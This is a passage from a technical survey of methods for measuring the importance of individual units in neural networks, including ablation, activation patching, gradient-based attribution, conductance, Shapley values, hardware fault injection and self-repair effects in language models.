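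By this measure, selectivity did matter, because ablating more selective units caused larger falls in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, accepted that the relationship was real but called it relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The two studies are compatible because selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's overall importance and a better, though still weak, predictor of whether a particular class depends on it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the total size of a unit's weights predicted overall importance better than selectivity did, and it also helped to predict damage to single classes.

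Two later studies looked at how the damage is distributed. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, which reached 94.6% accuracy. Removing one unit in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points overall and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Four of the 20 units hardly mattered, and removing one of these lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The large effects are unsurprising in such a small layer, where few other units can supply the same information.

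Removing some units improved accuracy on particular digits, even when it reduced accuracy overall. In one case, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had traded accuracy on a few digits for accuracy on many others. They also found that removing certain pairs of units together did more harm than the two separate removals added together, which is evidence that both units carried some of the same information.

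In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they had trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they used the training photographs to rank the units by the effect of removing each one. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on separate photographs. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

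| Units removed | Ski resort against all other places (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The first column gives ski resorts and other places equal weight, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%. If the network rarely mistakes other places for ski resorts, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts when it scores 81.4% and about 7% when it scores 53.5%.

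The last row comes from the reverse test, in which Bau and colleagues kept the 20 most important units and removed the rest. This tests whether the 20 units are sufficient, while removing them tests whether they are necessary. For ski resorts, they were necessary and nearly sufficient. The result held across the 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those units reduced it by an average of 3.6 points.

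Bau and colleagues also found that units which best matched a recognisable concept, such as an object or a material, were important to many classes. Units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. This fits Morcos and colleagues' caveat about features, since a snow detector would help to recognise several kinds of place and so have low selectivity for any one of them.

### Replacement values in reward models

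Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can use the scores in training. They trained some reward models to prefer helpful responses, some to prefer harmless ones and some to do both, starting from six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data, set these to zero and tested how often the model still preferred the better of two responses. Zeroing these neurons affected the results more than zeroing randomly chosen ones.

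Tanwar and Atanasova also tried mean ablation but rejected it because its results varied much more across models, which they said made the analysis less reliable. The table gives four of their 18 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. The accuracies before ablation come from a separate validation set.

| Reward model | Before ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
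| GPT-2 large, harmless | 72.1% | 68.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-2 medium, both aims | 68.2% | 48.6% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, both aims | 73.2% | 48.4% | 71.7% |
| SmolLM2 360M, both aims | 68.5% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

Low variance is a weak reason to prefer zero ablation. Guessing between two responses gives a score of 50%, and half of the 18 zero-ablation results are within three points of that. Models reduced to guessing will all score about the same, so the low variance may just reflect how much damage zero ablation did.

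Zero and the mean are both constants, so both erase the same information about the response. If the later layers were linear, the two methods would give identical accuracies, because any constant would shift the scores of both responses by the same amount. By Li and Janson's argument, the difference between the two columns is spoofing. In SmolLM2 1.7B, accuracy stayed near its original level when the neurons were set to their average values, so what they detected in each response seems to have mattered little. The collapse under zero ablation then reflects how later layers react to zeros more than the loss of that information. Selecting neurons with a high average activation makes this problem worse, because zero is furthest from their normal values.

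Mean ablation wasn't clearly better than zero ablation, doing less damage in nine of the 18 comparisons and more in the other nine. The 6.7% for SmolLM2 360M is especially strange, because a model that has lost information should guess, not choose the worse response 93% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the three training runs differed little. The remaining neurons may favour the wrong response when the ablated ones are held constant, or there may be an error in the calculation. Optimal ablation would have been a useful third comparison.

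When Tanwar and Atanasova removed the selected neurons from the harmless models, accuracy fell on most tests of harmlessness but rose on several tests of helpfulness. Their main conclusion was that these neurons support one aim and work against the other. However, the scores mostly moved towards chance, or 50%, whether they started above or below it. Accuracy at rejecting responses to dangerous requests fell from 96% to 72%, while accuracy on requests that only sound dangerous, where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal, rose from 6% to 33%. A model with a strong preference for refusals will do well on the first test and badly on the second, and weakening that preference in any way will bring both scores closer to chance. On the two-way tests, none of the harmless models' average scores that started below 50% rose above 53%, so the ablation gives little evidence that the neurons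 had been suppressing a preference for helpful answers.

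## Estimating a unit's importance from noise and gradients

The animal classifier has 100 hidden units, so ablating each one in turn takes seconds, but large models have far more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat a neuron as a separate unit at every token of the prompt. This gives 2.7 billion units for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At ten runs per second, ablating them all would take more than eight years.

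Researchers therefore disturb many units in the same run, or use gradients to estimate what each ablation would do. They can then check the highest-ranked units by actually ablating them.

### Noise

In each run, the researcher adds an independent random amount to every activation and records the change in the output. She then correlates these changes with the noise that each unit received. Suppose one unit causes 1% of the variance in the output, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. After 2,500 runs, the standard error of a correlation is 0.02, so this unit's correlation is about five standard errors from zero. The same runs can be used to estimate the importance of every unit, whether there are 100 or 300,000. However, among 300,000 units the largest correlation due to chance would be about 0.09, so weaker units would be hard to distinguish from chance.

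The size of the noise matters. If the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the slope of the loss cancels out on average, and the expected rise in loss is about

½ × c × σ²

where c is the curvature of the loss with respect to the activation. Suppose unit A's activation has a standard deviation of 10 and a curvature of 0.01, and unit B's has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Noise with σ = 1 raises the loss by 0.005 for A and 0.5 for B. If the noise has the same variance as the unit's own activation, the rises are 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B. The network is very sensitive to B, but B hardly varies in normal use.

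Scaling the noise to each unit's own variance, as Morcos and colleagues did, also keeps the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations from affecting its measured importance. In the animal classifier, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. After this change, fixed-size noise would make the unit look less important, while scaled noise would give the same result as before.

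### Hardware faults

Engineers who design chips for neural networks study a different disturbance, in which radiation, unstable voltage or ageing flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. They use "neuron resilience" to mean how well the network tolerates errors in a neuron's output.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, flipping the last bit changes it by only 0.00000006, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes weight faults, which corrupt stored parameters and persist across inputs, from neuron faults, which corrupt temporary layer outputs.

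A researcher injects a fault by flipping a bit in software, then runs the network and compares its output with the original. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) checked their simulator against real hardware and found agreement to within 12%. Fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude between models and types of layer.

Estimating the probability of a wrong answer by fault injection, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 random faults. Doing this separately for each of the 32 bit positions in one layer takes about 307,000. In *DeepVigor+*, Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024) instead work out how far a neuron's output would have to move to change the classification, and then how often a flipped bit would move it that far. Together with sampling, this needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer simulations than the best existing method, with an error below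 1%. They consider gradients unsuitable because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while a fault can cause a very large one.

Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, in *Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management* (2018), predicted the resilience of individual neurons in image classifiers. They protected neurons according to these predictions, simulated hardware faults and reported better accuracy than with earlier methods. In the later *An Efficient Bit-Flip Resilience Optimization Method for Deep Neural Networks*, they note that a network tolerates most errors, but one flipped bit in the output of a critical neuron can badly reduce its accuracy.

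A neuron that is critical in this sense may be unimportant under ablation. If its activation is 0.5 and its outgoing weight is small, setting the activation to zero changes little, but a fault that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ will overwhelm everything else in the layer. Hardware resilience scores therefore show which neurons need protection, but not which carry useful information.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single faults into three language models on 13 tasks. Faults did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than later in the answer. Layers that reduce the number of dimensions amplified errors, while layers that increase it dampened them. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) flips many parameter bits in the same run, at a chosen error rate, and warns that the resulting infinite or undefined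 values can spread through the attention layers.

### Causal tracing and activation patching

Noise can also help to locate a particular piece of information. This is the purpose of causal tracing, the method behind Li and Janson's test of fact recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs for each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher stores every activation.
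2. In the corrupted run, she adds noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, she uses the same noisy embeddings but sets one internal state back to its clean value.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The total effect of the corruption is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the indirect effect of the restored state is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.

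Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, almost half. At this token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP blocks and only 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

A restored state contains everything that earlier layers have added at that token, whereas an MLP block's output is one layer's contribution. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that restoring a single layer's contribution has little effect, so researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers. A window makes the effect easier to see but locates it less precisely. Using windows, the paper found similar early and late sites in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing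 from left to right.

Activation patching replaces the noise with an activation from a second real prompt. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the clean prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and the reference prompt names Beijing. The researcher copies one activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and measures how much the loss on "Spain" rises. This is the counterfactual ablation that Li and Janson used for comparison. The researcher can also copy an activation from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run to see whether "Spain" appears. Exact patching still takes one run per unit in either direction.

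### Activation times gradient

A gradient can replace most of these runs. Let a be a unit's activation, a′ the value that would replace it, and L the loss. If the loss were a straight line in a, the replacement would change it by

(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

where ∂L/∂a is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives this slope for every unit in one backward pass. For zero ablation, a′ = 0 and the estimate is −a × ∂L/∂a.

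For example, ablating unit 37 lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.50 and raised the loss by 0.47. If the unit affects only the "dog" logit, it must have contributed 1.39 to that logit. Before ablation, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 1, or −0.20, so the estimated rise in loss is 0.20 × 1.39 = 0.28. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because the slope gets steeper as the probability falls.

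Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used this estimate to shrink image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They repeatedly removed the feature map with the lowest score, trained the network further and recomputed the scores. VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, so choosing each map by exact ablation would have required thousands of evaluations per removal.

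They took the absolute value of each photograph's score before averaging. In a fully trained network, the slopes on different photographs largely cancel, so a signed average would be close to zero even for a unit with large effects. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) includes the same score among its methods for finding a smaller network that preserves a chosen feature.

Attribution patching applies the formula with a′ taken from a reference prompt. It needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which is enough to score all 2.7 billion units in the Chinchilla example.

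The straight-line estimate fails when a unit pushes a later function into a flat region (saturation). Suppose a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), receives an input of 6, all of it from one unit. The output is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.00247, so the estimated effect of removing the unit is 6 × 0.00247 = 0.015. Removing it actually lowers the input to 0 and the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. The estimate is 34 times too small, so the unit would appear near the bottom of a ranking.

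The estimate can also be too large. Suppose the next unit passes on only the amount above 1, and the activation is 1.1. The slope is 1, so the formula gives an effect of 1.1, but zeroing the activation lowers the output by only 0.1.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, deal with saturation by using slopes from a whole range of inputs. They start from a baseline input that carries no information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real one. A unit's conductance is

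sum over small steps of ∂F/∂y × (change in y during the step)

where F is the network's output and y is the unit's activation. (The exact definition is the integral that this sum approaches as the steps get smaller.) In the sigmoid example, with a baseline activation of 0, three steps of size 2 are enough. The slopes in the middle of the steps, at 1, 3 and 5, are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007. Their sum times 2 is 0.497, almost exactly the true effect.

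The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) studied robot controllers in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* and got better results from the related method for input pixels when they used an average image as the baseline instead of a black one.

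Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with real ablation in an ImageNet classifier. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten filters that each score ranked highest.

| Score | Correlation with ablation effect |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

They caution that ablating one filter at a time resembles computing a gradient, so the test favours activation × gradient. This is a fair defence of conductance as a way to divide up a prediction, but activation × gradient is still the better choice for predicting the effect of a single ablation. The correlations also cover a different set of filters for each score and don't show whether a score missed important filters.

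Conductance did better in other tests. Ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, was enough to change the predicted label. When Dhamdhere and colleagues trained new classifiers on only five filters chosen by each score, those classifiers averaged 69% accuracy with conductance and 57% with activation × gradient. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to about three points.

### AtP\*

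Kramár and colleagues introduce AtP\*, a version of attribution patching that corrects two errors that hide important units. One is saturation inside attention heads. A head compares a list of numbers called a query with others called keys, and a softmax turns the results into weights that determine how much each token contributes. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, like the sigmoid at 6, so the gradient can understate a unit's importance. AtP\* computes the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

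The other error occurs when a unit's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit directly raises the loss by 10 and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient slightly overstates the second effect as 9.99, the total estimate is 0.01. AtP\* recomputes the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values. In a ten-layer model, the estimate is 10 when the gradient through the later layer is zeroed, and the corrected average is about 1.1. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. The correction is less necessary when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

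A researcher can discover overestimates by actually patching the highest-ranked units, but she won't check low-scoring units, so underestimates can go unnoticed. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining units and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given unit with that of groups that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any unit that the ranking missed. Feldman and Zhang compared random training subsets in the same way.

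In tests on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important units with fewer runs than the alternatives, and AtP\* missed fewer of these units than attribution patching did. The methods were only somewhat worse on two unrelated pieces of text. But the tests covered few prompts because exact patching took so long, and the straight-line estimate may be worse for whole layers, where the changes are larger.

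### Optimal Brain Damage

The pruning method of Le Cun and colleagues uses curvature instead of the slope. Deleting a parameter w changes it by −w. If training has reached a minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero, and the first remaining term is

rise in loss ≈ ½ × h × w²

where h is the parameter's entry on the diagonal of the Hessian. This has the same form as the formula for noise, with w² in place of the noise variance.

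Influence functions use this same Hessian for training data. In the three-point regression, its single entry is 14/3 and θ is 1.643. Deleting θ makes every prediction zero and should raise the average loss by ½ × 14/3 × 1.643² = 6.30. The actual rise is the same because this loss is exactly quadratic. An influence function divides by the same 14/3 to find how far θ moves when a data point is removed. Sharper curvature along a direction therefore makes single examples less influential and increases the rise in loss when the parameter is deleted.

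Optimal Brain Damage ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe interactions between weights. Suppose the output is the sum of two weights, both equal to 1, and the loss is half the squared difference from a target of 2. The formula correctly estimates that deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5. Adding the two estimates gives 1 for deleting both, but the loss actually rises by 2.

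Molchanov and colleagues found that Optimal Brain Damage was 30 times slower than activation × gradient at scoring feature maps, though they note that a better implementation might be only 50% slower. They could use the slope of the loss because they took absolute values for each photograph, whereas Optimal Brain Damage uses the average loss, whose slope is zero at the minimum.

### Neuron Shapley

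All estimates of single ablations have the same limitation as ablation itself. Suppose units A and B carry the same signal, and performance is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Ablating either unit alone has no effect.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the Data Shapley formula to hidden units. Suppose either of two units, A and B, is enough to raise an empty network's output from 0 to 1. Whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each unit a value of ½. Conductance also gives each unit ½ if the output is the smaller of A + B and 1, and both activations rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. The output's slope with respect to each activation is then 1 until both reach ½, and 0 after that.

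To estimate the values in a real network, Ghorbani and Zou again sample random orders, removing filters one after another by fixing each at its mean output. They stop when the network has lost almost all its accuracy. As the estimates improve, they keep sampling only the filters that might still belong in the top 100. For a network with 2,976 filters, this reduced the number of samples per filter from about 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases, and the values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the longer procedure. The total can still reach millions of runs.

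Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters by the paper's count. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, but this is a weak baseline when most filters matter little. As with Data Shapley, the values do not predict the effect of a single removal.

### Checking the estimates

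Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, used ablation to test two of the simpler rankings on two models that describe images, each with about 7 billion parameters. They masked the highest-ranked neurons in one type of layer, adding more until the output became meaningless. They did not measure the true effect of every neuron.

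In LLaVA-1.5, where neurons were ranked by activation alone, masking the top five made the model collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, and perplexity rose from between 2.1 and 3.3 to more than 7,000. In InstructBLIP, where neurons were ranked by activation × gradient, collapse required masking between 1,200 neurons (for cars) and 10,600 (for trains).

The LLaVA result shows that the ranking found a group of neurons that the model could not function without. Activation alone did badly in Dhamdhere and colleagues' test, so its usefulness as a measure of importance seems to depend on the network. Some of the damage may also be spoofing, as in Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, because here too the ranking favoured neurons with high activations. The InstructBLIP figures are harder to interpret, because the model may be more resilient or the ranking may have placed its critical neurons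 too low. Patching random groups of the lower-ranked neurons, as Kramár and colleagues do, would help distinguish these explanations.

The table compares the methods for scoring all the units in a network.

| Method | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation or patching | One run per unit and input | Exact for single replacements |
| Noise in all units | Thousands of runs, shared by all units | Finds strong units; weak ones disappear among chance correlations |
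| Activation × gradient | One forward and one backward pass; attribution patching adds a forward pass | Correlation of 0.92 with ablation for top ImageNet filters; fails under saturation and cancellation |
| AtP\* | Attribution patching, less than two further forward passes and one backward pass per layer | Misses fewer important units than attribution patching |
| Conductance | Gradients at many points along a path | Correlation of 0.79 in the same ImageNet test; handles saturation but depends on the baseline |
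| Optimal Brain Damage | 1.5 to 30 times as long as activation × gradient | Good for the first 30% or so of deleted parameters in Le Cun and colleagues' test; ignores interactions |
| Neuron Shapley | Up to millions of runs | Gives redundant units credit; does not estimate single ablations |

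## Why ablation can misjudge a unit

Unit 37 sits just before the output layer, so ablating it changes a logit by exactly the amount the unit had been adding. But a language model has dozens of layers, and ablating a unit changes the inputs and outputs of the components after it. These changes often make up for part of the unit's missing contribution, which is called self-repair. Even without self-repair, an ablation can give a misleading result if the effect is smaller than the rounding error or if the researcher scores the wrong tokens.

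### Direct and total effects

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the last step turns this total into logits. A component's direct effect on a logit is the amount its own output adds to that logit. Its total effect also includes whatever it causes later components to add. A researcher can compute the direct effect from a normal run, whereas an ablation measures the total effect.

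McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of ablating each layer of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers. But the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the logit lost when middle layers were ablated.

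*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the MLP change with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, ablating the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too, not because another component has taken over its function. The ablation correctly measures the 0.3 drop but doesn't show that the component was adding 1.

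Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating the head lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary training text, in several families of language models, and found it in many later layers. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

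Some of the repair requires no response from any later component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size (LayerNorm or a similar step). Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

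If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in a small Pythia model, zero ablation lowered S on every token they examined, and resample ablation lowered it on 91% of them.

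The researchers who first noticed backup heads suspected that dropout had trained the model to cope with missing parts. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that each layer may reduce the error left by previous layers, so a later head does a job if an earlier one has not. They give evidence for and against this, and think it unlikely that self-repair has a single clear mechanism.

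### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted.

In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried much of the verdict. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. If a is the activation on the current statement, a′ the activation on its partner and m their midpoint, then setting the neuron to a value v gives it a dose of

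λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

| Value of the neuron | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −3 | +3 |

A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the reversed signal. In this example, zero ablation reverses the signal at three times its normal strength on the true statement and triples the correct signal on the false one, rather than removing the signal. If the two activations were 3.1 and 2.9, the doses would be −30 and +30. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but not for every pair. With all the standard replacement values, the dose depends on the data and differs between pairs of statements.

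Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond to a chosen dose. A unit's contribution E is the amount by which the margin for the correct verdict falls when the unit receives the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs. They found that

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the rate at which the contribution changes with the dose. They call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

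Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. At the normal dose it contributes −1.0, which works against the verdict. It contributes 0.5 at zero and 2.0 at −1. According to the law, the unit was already responding to the core in the normal model, and ablating the core removed what it was responding to. But a researcher who compares only the normal and ablated models sees the unit's contribution change from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and may conclude that the unit switched on to replace the core.

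Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that the core can influence, all chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, which indicates that they respond to the core. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. To test whether the responses were linear, the researchers fitted a line to each unit's contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured its contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This rules out a unit that does nothing until the signal is nearly gone, but some other smooth curves would also pass the test.

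γ also tended to be larger for units whose input weights line up with the core's output weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, although the weights predicted only the ranking of γ, not its sign or exact size.

Reversing the core's signal lowered the margins for the correct verdicts by 52.7% to 56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the share of the verdict that the core carries, but reversing every activation in the model would lower the total margin by 200%, because it would turn each statement into its partner and make the margin equally large in the wrong direction. If the whole model counts as 100%, the core's share is therefore between 26% and 28%, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons.

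The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, beyond which the response levels off. Zero ablation can fall far outside this range, and in such cases the law explains why self-repair appears but doesn't predict its size. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they examined to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The interventions differ, because replacing a whole head usually shrinks the residual stream, while reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily do so.

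The main evidence comes from one task, a true-or-false verdict read at a single token. The only other test was the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

### Ablating again after the first removal

In the same name task, three attention heads normally copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the margin between the correct name and the other one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads make up most of the difference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by ablating every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads. A head's score is

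(size of its effect after the removal) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

where the size is an average squared change in the logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities. Suppose a backup's effect grows from 0.01 to 0.25. Its score is 0.24. A head that matters equally in both cases, with an effect of 0.40 each time, scores zero, as does a head that never matters. Each candidate needs only two runs per input, plus two that all candidates share.

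The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed in the intact model alone and 75.8% for effects measured only after the three heads were removed. The ranking was less precise near the top, with an average precision of 0.557, because only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage the removal does.

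Finding the known backups is a somewhat easy test, because researchers first identified them with a similar comparison before and after removal. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they removed the three main heads and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead, so the high-scoring heads were doing the repair. Results elsewhere were weaker. Across 12 cases covering several kinds of head, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out was only 0.12.

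Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of a connection that was active from the start. Gong and colleagues' own measurements don't fit the word "dormant" well. The backups already added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and they added 1.68 after the main heads were removed. Their contribution also grew step by step as more main heads were removed.

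The two accounts can both be right about a unit that looks dormant. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a unit contributes nothing at the normal dose, 1 at a dose of zero and 2 at −1. Scores from the intact model would miss this unit, as Gong and colleagues prove can happen, even though its connection to the core never changed. The accounts conflict over whether some backups have a threshold below which they do not respond. Comparing two states cannot settle this, so all eight backups would have to be tested at graded doses.

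The accounts also lead to different searches. The counterweight described earlier contributes −1.0 normally and 0.5 when the core's signal is gone. This change adds 1.5 to the margin, more than many backups would. But the counterweight's squared effect falls from 1.00 to 0.25, so conditional co-ablation would score it −0.75 and rank it below an irrelevant head. This may be one reason the scores agree only weakly with measured repair outside the original circuit.

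### Effects below the measurement floor

Even without self-repair, the effect of removing a single neuron from a language model may be too small to measure for most neurons. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 250,880 MLP neurons. Mishra measured how much the loss on the reasoning text rose without a given neuron, and the median change was 0.000024. To find the smallest detectable change, Mishra also made a meaningless change about the size of a rounding error, which moved the loss by about 0.0001, four times the median.

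He also scored the neurons on two halves of the data and compared the rankings. The table shows the rank correlation for single neurons and for groups removed together.

| Neurons removed together | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Mishra concludes that researchers should not score units smaller than groups of about 100 neurons or whole attention heads.

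He attributes the problem to cancellation between neurons. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, he compared the effect of removing the group with the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50 and typically about ten times as large as the group's effect. This is odd for cancellation, because if some neurons helped and others hurt by similar amounts, the sum of their effects would be small too. A large sum with the wrong sign means either that the neurons interact strongly or that the measurements of single neurons share an error.

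Random rounding errors that differ from run to run cannot explain it, since the sum would then be negative about half the time, and the chance of 50 negative sums would be about one in 10¹⁵. An error shared by all the single-neuron measurements could explain it. The model ran in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and every single-neuron effect is calculated by subtracting the intact model's loss. Suppose rounding made that loss too high by 0.00003, well below the floor. Each neuron's effect would then be too low by 0.00003, and the sum over 100 neurons would be too low by 0.003. The group's effect would be too low by only 0.00003, because measuring it takes a single subtraction. If the sum and the group effect were both truly 0.0003, Mishra would have measured −0.0027 for the sum and 0.00027 for the group, which have opposite signs and differ by a factor of ten, without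 any cancellation.

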